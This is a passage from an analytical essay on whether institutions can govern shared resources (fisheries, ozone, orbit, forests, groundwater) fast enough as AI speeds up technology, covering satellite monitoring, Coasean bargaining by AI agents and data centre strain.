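The ozone problem was also politically easier to solve. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. People in rich countries feared skin cancer, so their governments had reason to act even if others didn't. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of refusing to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

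Governments also acted before they could agree on a complete ban. The original protocol only required them to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. They tightened it repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996. Dietz and colleagues show that concentrations of the main ozone-depleting gases were rising faster than those of carbon dioxide before the protocol, but were rising more slowly by the early 1990s and then levelled off.

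Canada thought it had already solved the problem of overfishing cod. Foreign factory trawlers had nearly wiped out the stock, so in 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and sent most of the trawlers away. Government scientists then believed the cod were recovering, and Canada set generous quotas, licensed more fishers and subsidised new boats.

Dietz and colleagues trace the mistake to how scientists assessed the stock. The scientists treated several distinct populations as one, ignored how much the number of young fish varied from year to year, and adjusted their estimates to match the catches of offshore trawlers. Those catches looked healthy because, as at Lofoten, crews could still find dense schools when the stock was thin. Officials ignored inshore fishers, who were catching smaller and smaller cod and doubted the assessments.

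Better information would have helped, but only to a limited extent. In 1989, scientists revised their estimates and advised cutting the quota by more than half, to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have put thousands of people out of work. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. (Dietz and colleagues' article gives the year of the closure as 2002, evidently in error.)

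### Recovery after regulation

Canada reopened the commercial cod fishery in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 800,000 tonnes that fleets caught at their peak in 1968. Most overfished stocks can recover much faster than the cod has if managers act earlier. In a 2013 study of 153 overfished stocks, Philipp Neubauer and colleagues found that most could recover within about ten years if managers cut fishing quickly. Stocks that had been heavily fished for a long time took longer, and their recovery was less certain.

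Christopher Costello and colleagues reached a similar estimate in 2016 for 4,713 fisheries that supplied 78% of the world's reported catch. With sound management, the median fishery would reach a healthy level in less than ten years. This projection assumes that governments adopt the rules and fishers obey them.

In 2020, Ray Hilborn and colleagues published data on scientifically assessed stocks that supply about half the world's catch. On average these stocks had been growing, and by 2016 they were above the level managers aim for. In regions with little management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and fish were about half as abundant.

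The comparison doesn't prove that management made the whole difference, because rich countries assess more of their stocks and also have more alternative jobs for fishers. In 2024, Graham Edgar and colleagues compared old assessments with later ones of the same stocks. The early assessments had often been too optimistic, especially for overfished stocks, and some reported recoveries disappeared once more data came in. Canada also overestimated its cod stocks in the 1980s. The share of stocks that FAO rates as sustainable has fallen slightly, which also counts against a general recovery.

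Even with those corrections, the evidence that rules work is fairly strong. But it shows little about how soon governments adopt them. Riekhof and Noack argue that waiting can sometimes be rational when rules would cost more than they save.

### The conditions that make governance easier

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern reviewed what researchers had learned about why some communities and countries manage shared resources well. They write that effective governance is "easier to achieve" under five conditions:

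- People can monitor the resource and its use at fairly low cost, and can check and understand the results.
- The resource, the number of users, technology, and economic and social conditions change at a moderate rate.
- Users meet often and know one another well, which builds trust and makes it cheaper to keep an eye on everyone.
- Users can keep outsiders away at fairly low cost.
- Users support monitoring and enforcement.

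Dietz and colleagues claim only that moderate change helps governance, though people sometimes cite the article as if rapid change made governance impossible. They do say that long-lived local institutions "often fail when rapid change occurs", and that few places meet all five of the conditions that help. They compare making rules to a coevolutionary race, since new technology can make an old rule useless and people keep finding ways around the rules.

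Dietz and colleagues contrast two fisheries in Maine to show how much users' support for the rules can matter. Lobster fishers helped shape the rules on their own catch, and almost everyone obeyed them. For cod and similar fish, officials imposed rules based on models that the fishers didn't believe, and many fishers ignored the rules. The lobster fishery survived and the other declined. Dietz and colleagues do not credit the rules with the sharp rise in lobster numbers after 1986, which probably had other causes.

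Support of this kind takes time to build. A government can import a satellite tracking system in a year, but fishers and officials may need twenty years to learn to trust each other. This is the main reason to expect rapid technological change to be a problem even for competent institutions.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They imagine that the changes of 1925 to 2025 had all happened by 1935. The first atomic bomb test would then have come less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

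Faster change is dangerous when some things don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but people still need time to think and to persuade one another, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of American regulators in 2020, who held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule that required 15 days' public notice.

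MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on the amount of research that AI could do. They calculate that such progress would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches that of humans. They accept that experiments and equipment shortages would slow progress, but expect enough extra research effort to fit the century into the decade anyway.

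Part of their reply weakens the forecast for natural resources. They say that a century's worth of progress could come mostly from fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, even if other fields hardly advanced. Better mathematics alone doesn't help a fishing crew catch more cod. They also warn that an industrial explosion could bring an intense wave of resource extraction and damage to wildlife that is hard to reverse, but that warning depends on robots, which they expect to set off the explosion.

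They don't think people need to solve every problem in advance. Advanced AI may be there to help with challenges that arrive late, so they see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for instance. But they think some problems arrive before AI can solve them, including new weapons and attempts to seize power. In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to prevent it comes early, as with rules for space. They add that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily speed this up dramatically.

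By MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, dealing with a copper shortage can probably wait for advanced AI, but protecting a fish stock close to collapse can't. They do not sort natural resources this way themselves.

Their forecast can also be compared with the delays in the table. At the 2% a year that Palomares and Pauly found, harvesting productivity rises about sevenfold in a century. For the same rise to happen in a decade, productivity would have to grow by 22% a year. If prices and outside earnings didn't change, the open-access stock in the bay would then settle at $0.11K$ instead of $0.8K$. None of the five resources in the table had an effective binding rule within ten years of people recognising the harm. To keep pace with technology as well as they did in the past, governments would have to cut the median delay from 22 years to about two.

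AI could plausibly shorten parts of the delay. For ozone, eleven of the fifteen years passed between the first warning and the discovery of the hole, and faster science might have saved several of them. Once formal negotiations began in December 1986, governments agreed on the protocol in nine months. The high-seas treaty took so long mainly because governments disagreed over who should profit from the genes of deep-sea creatures and how much power a new body should have. Faster research wouldn't have settled either question.

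Faster computers would not make damaged resources recover any sooner. Cod need several years to mature, and the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years.

### A million satellites

Earth orbit is a shared resource whose rules are still unfinished. New countries are hard to keep out, and each satellite adds to the risk of collision for all the others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all countries to use and bars them from claiming territory there. Each government licenses its own companies, and a UN agency coordinates radio frequencies, but no treaty limits the number of satellites.

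The American scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that collisions in orbit could create debris that caused further collisions. The UN endorsed voluntary guidelines on debris in 2007. By the measure used in the table, 48 years have now passed without a binding international limit on debris.

The number of satellites grew slowly for most of that time. About 2,000 working satellites circled the Earth in 2019. By 17 November 2026 there were about 15,800, according to European Space Agency figures in Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX's Starlink internet network accounts for roughly two thirds of them.

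The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, was at first somewhat cautious about this growth. In December 2022 it allowed 7,500 of the 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX wanted and put off a decision on the rest, partly because of debris, as Gizmodo's *SpaceX Gets ‘Partial’ FCC Approval to Deploy Second-Generation Starlink Satellites* reports. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) raised the number to 15,000.

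On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch a million more satellites. These satellites, called Starmind, would be data centres for AI and run on near-constant sunlight. The company described them as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use all the power of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It also asked the commission to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that companies forfeit if they miss them. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, but the FCC approved it on 25 November, less than ten months after SpaceX applied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

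The satellites will mainly communicate by laser, and the FCC approved only the radio links they need for backup and emergencies, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The commission set deadlines, but it gave SpaceX more than the nine years it usually allows for a whole network. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or it loses the authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

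The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. At that height, thin air usually drags a dead satellite down within a couple of decades, but at 1,000 kilometres debris can stay up for many centuries. A Russian news report, *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), puts 998,240 of the satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If that is right, nearly the whole network still needs approval for its debris plan. SpaceX wanted to send some dead satellites into higher orbits or around the Sun, and the FCC told it to apply again with better evidence.

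If satellites moved at random through the same region, the number of pairs that could collide would be

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

Going from 15,800 satellites to a million would multiply the number of pairs by about 4,000. Working satellites steer around one another and keep to assigned orbits, so their collision risk would rise much less than that. But failed satellites can't steer, and a 1% failure rate would leave 10,000 of them.

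SpaceX has a strong interest in preventing collisions because it owns so many of the satellites they would destroy. It has less reason to protect the view of the night sky or to save other operators' fuel. Libnanews notes that the licence creates no fund to pay other operators for dodging Starmind satellites. International law makes a country liable for a collision in space only if it was at fault. The FCC declined to do a full environmental review and said that emissions from the rocket launches lay outside its authority, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, citing Ars Technica.

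The FCC has adapted quickly, but mostly to allow more use. In August 2025 it voted unanimously to speed up satellite licensing, and one commissioner said the aim was to keep policy up to speed with innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025). Congress, meanwhile, has spent nearly a decade trying to pass a comprehensive law on commercial space activity, as Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* notes. A general limit would need agreement among rivals, and in this case among countries, whereas permission needs only one agency and one company to agree.

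### Early claims that last

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that early users of space could gain control that nobody can later undo. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually far outgrow industry on Earth. A country or company that got there first could turn a few years' lead into a permanent advantage without attacking anyone. They compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still holds most of it.

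The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating the Moon or an asteroid, but it doesn't clearly bar a company from mining one and keeping the metal. The United States gave its citizens the right to do this in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

Orbit is harder to hold than land. Satellites wear out within years and have to be replaced. The Starmind licence lasts 15 years from the first working satellite and gives SpaceX no protection from radio interference by others. SpaceX's physical presence could be more lasting, however. A company with a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,000 kilometres would leave later operators little safe room there, regardless of the treaty's terms on territory. A regulator would also find it much harder to shrink a network that millions of customers used than to refuse it at the start.

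MacAskill and Moorhouse propose rules that would take effect only if a set condition were met. For example, governments could agree now that once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's, nobody may claim resources in space without UN approval. Countries that doubt this will ever happen have little to lose by signing. Countries also have more reason to agree while nobody knows which of them will be ahead, since a sure fifth of the resources is worth more to most countries than a one-in-five chance of all of them.

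### Crises, advance rules and slower growth

Governments sometimes act far faster than the table suggests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a treaty requiring countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents was in force. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the US Congress passed a strict law on oil pollution within 17 months. An AI boom that caused sudden, visible damage might provoke a response just as fast.

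Chernobyl led to a treaty that required little of the countries that signed it. A crisis also helps only if it comes while the resource can still be saved. Canada closed its cod fishery within months of realising how few fish were left, but the closure came thirty years too late. An aquifer may never produce a crisis, because the water level falls a little each year and the wells run dry one by one.

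Governments have also written rules before the pressure arrived. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining in Antarctica, where nobody had opened a mine. In 2018, nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean, which had only recently begun to lose its summer ice. The agreement took effect in 2021 and lasts at least until 2037. No fleet had ever fished there, so the agreement didn't put fishers out of work or leave companies with idle boats to pay off.

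These are the best precedents for governing resources under rapid technological change, because they don't depend on anyone reacting quickly. The same approach could work in a fishery already in use. The crews in the bay could agree now that each boat's fishing days will fall automatically whenever surveys show that harvesting productivity has risen. That would spare them a new vote each time the sonar improved, though they would still need inspectors good enough to enforce the shorter season.

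Growth may also be slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, but admit that AI could be only as important as the personal computer or the internet. The plans for space may slip too. SpaceX expects to launch its first orbital data centres as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Amazon calls the scheme a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". If SpaceX has only one satellite working at the 2033 deadline, it will have to launch an average of 137 a day to reach 100,000 two years later. To go from half a million in 2038 to a million in 2040, it would have to launch about 685 a day. Operators worldwide put just over 4,000 payloads into orbit in 2025, or about 11 a day.

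Slower growth would give institutions more time, though all five cases in the table happened at ordinary speed. Suppose the crews in the bay take 22 years, the median in the table, to agree on a limit, and that prices and outside earnings stay the same. If harvesting productivity grows by 5% a year, the open-access level falls from $0.8K$ to $0.27K$ before they act. At 2% a year, it still falls to $0.52K$.

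## Whether AI can strengthen monitoring, enforcement and agreement

The crews in the bay have to agree on a limit and hold one another to it. AI could help with both, and it has already made overuse much easier to detect. But detection helps only if someone can identify the offender and is willing to act.

### Finding boats that stay silent

Large ships carry Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponders, which broadcast the ship's identity, position and speed to prevent collisions. Fishing crews can switch theirs off, and many don't have to carry one. Radar satellites can still find these boats, even at night or under cloud. They send microwaves down to the sea and measure the reflections, which are stronger from a hull than from the water around it.

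Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, searched radar images from 2017 to 2021. Their program flags a pixel when its brightness $x$ satisfies

$$x>\mu+n\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness of the surrounding water, and $n$ is a threshold between 14 and 24. A neural network then checks that the bright spot is a real object and estimates its length. Another judges whether it is a fishing boat from its length and from maps of the surrounding area, which include depth, temperature and distance from port. The researchers compared the results with AIS records and found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. That doesn't make them illegal, since some had no duty to carry AIS and others may report privately to their governments.

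The images cover a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three quarters of industrial activity takes place. Paolo and colleagues detected over 95% of vessels longer than 50 metres, around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, and about 60% of those between 15 and 20 metres. At most about 2% of detections were false alarms, although the share would be higher in an area with few boats. The fishing label was right about 90% of the time, but it is inferred from a boat's location and length rather than from seeing it fish, so a court would want more evidence.

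The share of fishing boats that don't broadcast their position varies a lot across the open ocean. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that these boats accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Newer work tries to learn more from each image and to get the results sooner. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's tonnage from radar, so a computer can check it against the ship's AIS record. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested software that runs on board a satellite and tracks changes in vessels, which could avoid the delay of sending whole images to the ground.

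Satellite sightings remove cheats quickly only if they often lead to penalties. Suppose an 18-metre boat spends half its time fishing illegally in the bay, and a satellite passes every six days. With a 60% detection rate, each pass has a 30% chance of finding the boat, so the first sighting comes after about 20 days on average. If only one sighting in twenty leads to the crew losing its licence, a cheat can still keep fishing for about 400 days on average, roughly the 13 months that inspectors took to catch one in the earlier example. If half of all sightings do, that falls to about 40 days.

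### Forests and groundwater

Forest clearing is easier to monitor by satellite because a clearing stays in place. Alert systems compare each new image with earlier ones and flag places where trees have disappeared. Johannes Reiche and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 98% of their radar alerts for the Congo Basin were correct and that the alerts detected 95% of clearings of at least 0.2 hectares. Such systems often use fairly simple statistics, so better AI may not add much. The alerts also don't show whether the owner had a permit, and checking that requires reliable land records.

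Groundwater is harder to monitor. Since 2002, the GRACE satellites and their successors have measured small changes in the Earth's gravity as aquifers lose water. They can show that an aquifer several hundred kilometres across is shrinking, but not which farm is responsible. OpenET, a service covering the western United States, uses satellite images to estimate how much water evaporates from each field and its crops. In 2024, John Volk and colleagues compared its monthly estimates for cropland with measurements taken on the ground and found an average error of about 17%.

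A regulator then has to subtract rain and river water to work out how much the farmer pumped, which adds further error. But measuring evaporation is useful because evaporated water is lost to the aquifer. As with the better nozzles in Kansas, farmers can drain an aquifer faster without pumping more, and a pump meter would not show it.

### Whether monitoring changes what people do

Most African coastal countries reserve a strip of sea near the shore for small-scale fishers. Agarwal and Englander (2025), in *Deterring Industrial Vessels from African Coastal Fisheries*, used Paolo's radar data to test whether industrial boats stay out, comparing the number of boats just inside and just outside the boundary in 20 countries. Depth, temperature and plankton change smoothly across the boundary, so a sudden jump in boats there is probably due to the ban. They found a jump in six of the 20 countries: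 Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Mauritania, Ghana and Guinea.

This comparison overstates the effect, because boats that leave the strip gather just outside it. Agarwal and Englander therefore used the pattern of boats further out to estimate how many would have fished in the strip without a ban. In five of the six countries, the ban reduced the number of industrial boats in the strip by an average of 46%. Many only moved a short way, so the number across each country's waters fell by 8 to 20%. A rough calculation suggests that small-scale fishers in the five countries catch 324,000 tons more a year as a result.

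In a survey of experts, the six successful countries had a median score of 92 out of 100 for the strength of their patrols and inspections, compared with 75 for the rest. The six do not have harsher legal penalties and are not noticeably richer. Six countries are too few to prove that patrols and inspections caused the success, but the pattern fits evidence from research on crime that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity.

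The study offers encouraging evidence about enforcement but little about AI's effect on it. The data end in 2021, three years before Paolo and colleagues published their map, so these governments had deterred the boats mainly by older methods. AI made it possible to measure their success properly. With AIS data alone, Agarwal and Englander would have found deterrence in ten cases and estimated the drop at Sierra Leone's boundary at 88% instead of 56%.

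It is also hard to tell how much marine reserves reduce fishing. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* describes a study in which 1,380 areas that ban industrial fishing had nine times fewer fishing vessels per square kilometre than unprotected coastal waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) included areas with weaker rules and found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas. It also found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its official category. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* concludes that bans appear to work because governments put them where few boats wanted to fish.

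A few reserves did displace fishing. *Are marine protected areas working?* reports that fishing in Palau's waters fell from 51,000 hours a year to 215 after full protection. These figures come from AIS vessel-tracking signals, so the second could miss boats that weren't transmitting, but there would have to be very many of them to explain a fall of more than 99%.

The best evidence that alerts themselves change behaviour comes from forests. Brazil has sent satellite alerts to its environmental police since 2004. Clouds sometimes hide clearings from the satellites, and inspectors then issue fewer fines in those places for reasons unrelated to the landowners. In 2023, Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used this variation to estimate that increasing enforcement by half cut deforestation by about 25%.

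Alerts can also help people outside government. In a trial in the Peruvian Amazon, Tara Slough and colleagues gave some Indigenous communities monthly deforestation alerts, and trained and paid local people to patrol. Tree loss was 52% lower than in the comparison communities in the first year and 21% lower in the second. The payments and training may have mattered as much as the alerts. Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied free alerts in 22 tropical countries and found that subscriptions reduced the probability of deforestation by 18% in Africa but had no clear effect elsewhere.

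Brazil also shows that forest clearing can rise despite satellite monitoring when officials stop responding. Yearly clearing in its Amazon fell from about 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 5,000 in 2012. It rose to about 13,000 in 2021 under President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government had weakened the environmental agencies, and fell to about 6,000 by 2025 under his successor. The satellites kept working throughout. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping network, reported that by May 2022 the federal environmental agency had acted on only about 2% of the clearings detected in the previous three years.

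### How users avoid detection

People adapt to gaps in monitoring. Brazil's first alert system missed clearings smaller than about 25 hectares, and small clearings then made up a growing share of deforestation. In the United States, some air-pollution monitors run only every sixth day. Eric Zou found in 2021 that pollution was 1.6% lower on those days, evidently because some people knew the schedule. Radar satellites follow a published timetable, and a skipper who knows it can leave an area closed to fishing before they pass.

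AI would make this kind of planning easier. A program could combine satellite orbits, patrol sightings and fish prices to work out where and when illegal fishing pays best. It could also generate a convincing false track for a boat to broadcast. *Opportunities and challenges for improving fisheries management through greater transparency* (Orofino, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) reports that vessels carrying AIS hid up to 6% of their activity by deliberately switching it off. Autonomous boats need no crew quarters, so owners could build them too small for today's radar to detect reliably.

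Inspectors can counter some of this by patrolling at random, combining several kinds of satellite and checking fish when boats land them. A large catch is harder to hide on a quay than a boat is at sea. Landing checks also help because, as Orofino and colleagues point out, tracking alone doesn't show which species a boat caught or how much. A satellite can help enforce a closed area, but the quota in the bay would still need a person or a camera to count the fish.

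### AI agents that bargain

Better data doesn't settle who should cut back. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (Manzoor, 2017) uses a mathematical model of resource users and finds that they overcome free-riding when they pay more attention to what others are doing than to the state of the resource. Some people hope AI could help users reach a bargain directly.

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. If a factory has the right to pollute, but its smoke harms the neighbours more than clean air would cost the factory, the neighbours can pay it to stop. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, but providing it would cost the factory more than the smoke harms them, the factory can pay them to accept the smoke. Either deal can leave both sides better off. In practice, the costs of finding everyone affected, negotiating a deal and enforcing it, which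 economists call transaction costs, are often more than the deal is worth.

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could remove most of the obstacles to bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If your child had asthma, your agent would ask a higher price for letting diesel trucks into your street, without having to reveal why. A delivery truck's agent would either pay you and your neighbours or choose another route. Ten thousand people near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly, when today organising one would cost them too much.

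A UK research agency's programme thesis by Obadia (2026) goes further, claiming that AI is already collapsing these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, also expect agents to greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but they warn of new problems, such as agents congesting a market with requests and firms making prices harder to compare. They study digital markets, where buyers can simply walk away from a bad offer, which the users of a river can't do.

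### A river with a thousand farms

Suppose a thousand farms take so much water from a river that the fishery at its mouth is failing. If they took a fifth less, they would lose \$20 million a year and people downstream would gain \$30 million, a net gain of \$10 million. If negotiating and administering the deal costs \$15,000 a farm each year, the total is \$15 million, which is more than the net gain, so no deal is made. If AI agents can do the work for \$100 a farm, the total is only \$100,000. Krier's argument is most persuasive in this case.

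The result still depends on who first holds the right to the water. If the people downstream hold it, the farms would have to pay them at least \$30 million to keep taking the extra fifth, which earns the farms only \$20 million, so they cut back. If the farms hold it, the people downstream have to pay them at least \$20 million. A poor fishing community may be able to raise only \$5 million, in which case the river stays low however good the community's agents are. Krier accepts this and calls the choice of initial rights a constitutional one that people have to make through democratic politics, though in many river basins people have been fighting over that choice for decades.

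Hold-outs can also block an agreement. If all thousand farms must consent, and each has an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each member privately states the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the answers into one offer, and everyone gets the same price. He argues that members gain nothing by exaggerating, since this could only make the deal fail.

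If everyone has a veto, however, the common price must satisfy the most demanding member, who can raise it by exaggerating. Honest differences in cost can also prevent a deal. If the cut costs the average farm \$20,000 but costs the farm whose crops need the most water \$35,000, paying everyone \$35,000 would cost \$35 million, more than the water is worth downstream. Krier also proposes charging people a fee that rises with the price they claim. This discourages bluffing, but it also penalises a farmer who really would lose a lot.

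Agreements to leave more water in a river are easier to reach, because not every farm has to take part. A buyer can accept offers from the farms that can give up water most cheaply and ignore the rest, as Australia's government has done in the Murray–Darling basin. But this works only if the other farms face enforced limits on how much water they take. Otherwise, they will pump whatever their neighbours leave in the river.

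Someone also has to pay for a fuller river, and everyone downstream benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to understate what the water is worth to them. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, when people can hide what a shared benefit is worth to them and anyone can refuse to take part, the chance of a voluntary deal falls towards zero as the group grows. This holds even if people can negotiate without effort or expense. AI agents would overcome the problem only if they could prove how much their owners valued the benefit, and the owners would have good reason not to let them. Governments usually solve the problem with a tax.

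Later generations have no agent to represent them. If draining the river now will cause \$100 million of damage in a century, an agent acting for them would pay about \$760,000 today to prevent it at a discount rate of 5% a year, or about \$37 million at 1%. The agent can't ask people who don't exist yet which rate to use, so someone alive now has to decide.

Krier leaves enforcement to the state, helped by escrow payments and reputation systems. An escrow account can release payment automatically, but only after someone has confirmed that the farm took less water. With a 17% error, a satellite estimate for one month could hardly distinguish a farm that had cut its water use by a fifth from one that hadn't, though part of the error would average out over a season. Physical checks need honest officials. In 2017, Australian journalists reported that some irrigators in New South Wales had tampered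 with meters and pumped water that taxpayers had bought for the environment, while state regulators did little about it.

*AI Mediators* (2026) argues that regulators and researchers should shape the design of AI agents to serve social welfare, because agents built only to win for their owners can leave everyone worse off. For the river, that could mean an official exchange with standard contracts and a fixed total amount of water, which would be much closer to government than the arrangement Krier describes in the opening pages.

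### Help with finding common ground

AI can also help people discuss what the limit should be. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statements most likely to win broad support, collected criticisms of the winning statement and revised it.

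Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The final statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view.

In 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues tried related methods on a much harder conflict, with about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. However, peacebuilders are unusually willing to compromise, and the statements were not binding.

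This kind of help addresses the problem Rehak raised, that people must choose an aim before a computer can optimise for it. The crews in the bay might use it to draft a quota acceptable to those on both large and small boats. But Tessler's participants gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a crew that accepts a smaller quota loses income the same year.

### Interests that benefit from overuse

The strongest objection is that many shared resources are in trouble because overuse benefits someone with the power to prevent change. Leaders sometimes have the information and don't welcome it. The Canadian minister who set the cod quota at nearly twice the recommended level had read the scientists' advice. In 2019, Brazil's government dismissed the head of its space research institute, Ricardo Galvão, after he defended satellite data that showed rising deforestation.

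Easier bargaining doesn't remove this obstacle either. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that people can't rely on a deal with whoever holds political power, because no higher authority can enforce it. Krier acknowledges the problem and suggests automated audits and public records of every deal, which would make it harder to break promises or take bribes unnoticed. But the government would have to adopt these checks on itself. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader adds that rich people may have better agents and that someone can still bribe the enforcer.

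Cheap evidence can help other people act when a government won't. David Kroodsma, one of the researchers behind the radar map, told Duke University that such monitoring was once available only to those who could pay but is now free to every country. Brazil's soy trade shows how much this can matter. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, and used satellite images to check compliance. Holly Gibbs and colleagues found in 2015 that the share of new soy fields in the region planted on recently deforested land had fallen from nearly 30% to about 1%.

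The agreement lasted almost twenty years before opponents in Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, found a way to attack it. The state withdrew tax breaks from companies that took part, and in January 2026 the traders' association said it would leave. The satellite evidence was better than ever by then, but traders now risked losing money if they refused the soy, whereas previously the risk had been losing customers if they bought it.

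By making agreements easier to reach, AI might also help weaker governments bargain with stronger buyers. In *A Fish Cartel for Africa*, Englander and Costello modelled what would happen if African countries sold fishing rights to foreign fleets as a bloc, as some Pacific countries do, instead of competing with one another. In their model, the countries would sell less access at a higher price, leaving 16% more fish in the water and raising their profits by 23%. AI could help the countries work out shares and check compliance. But Englander and Costello identify corruption as an obstacle, and an official who takes bribes for licences would gain nothing from a fairer deal for his country.

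Sometimes no outside buyer can insist. In 2009, Matthew Rodell and colleagues used GRACE data to show that northwest India had lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater in six years, mostly to irrigation. Punjab still gives its farmers free electricity for their pumps, and the biggest customer for their rice is the Indian government, which buys it at a guaranteed price. Politicians there know that the water table is falling, but they also want farmers' votes.

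## Data centres as a present-day test

Voters can also push politicians to restrain users of a shared resource. In 2026, Americans of both parties turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They use so much electricity and water that they strain some grids and towns. Data centres are an early test of whether rules can keep up with AI, but only for the resources that AI itself consumes.

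### Priced goods and shared resources

Electricity is an ordinary priced good. A utility meters it and can cut off anyone who doesn't pay. The side effects of generating it fall on shared resources, chiefly the atmosphere, which takes in the carbon dioxide from gas and coal plants.

Grid capacity is harder to classify. A utility can refuse to connect a new user, so access isn't open. But once demand nears what the plants and lines can deliver, every customer faces higher prices and a greater risk of blackouts. PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available. The price rose from about \$29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to \$270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added \$9.3 billion to the total cost, which all customers share.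 The IEA points out that on a grid with spare capacity, a large and steady customer can instead lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

The queue to connect to the grid can be closer to open access than the grid itself. By August 2026, developers had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts of connections in Texas, where the highest demand ever recorded was a little over 90 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). A place in the queue costs little compared with what it may be worth, so developers can apply at several sites for a single data centre. Each application slows the study of the others, much as each extra cow in Hardin's pasture leaves less grass for the rest.

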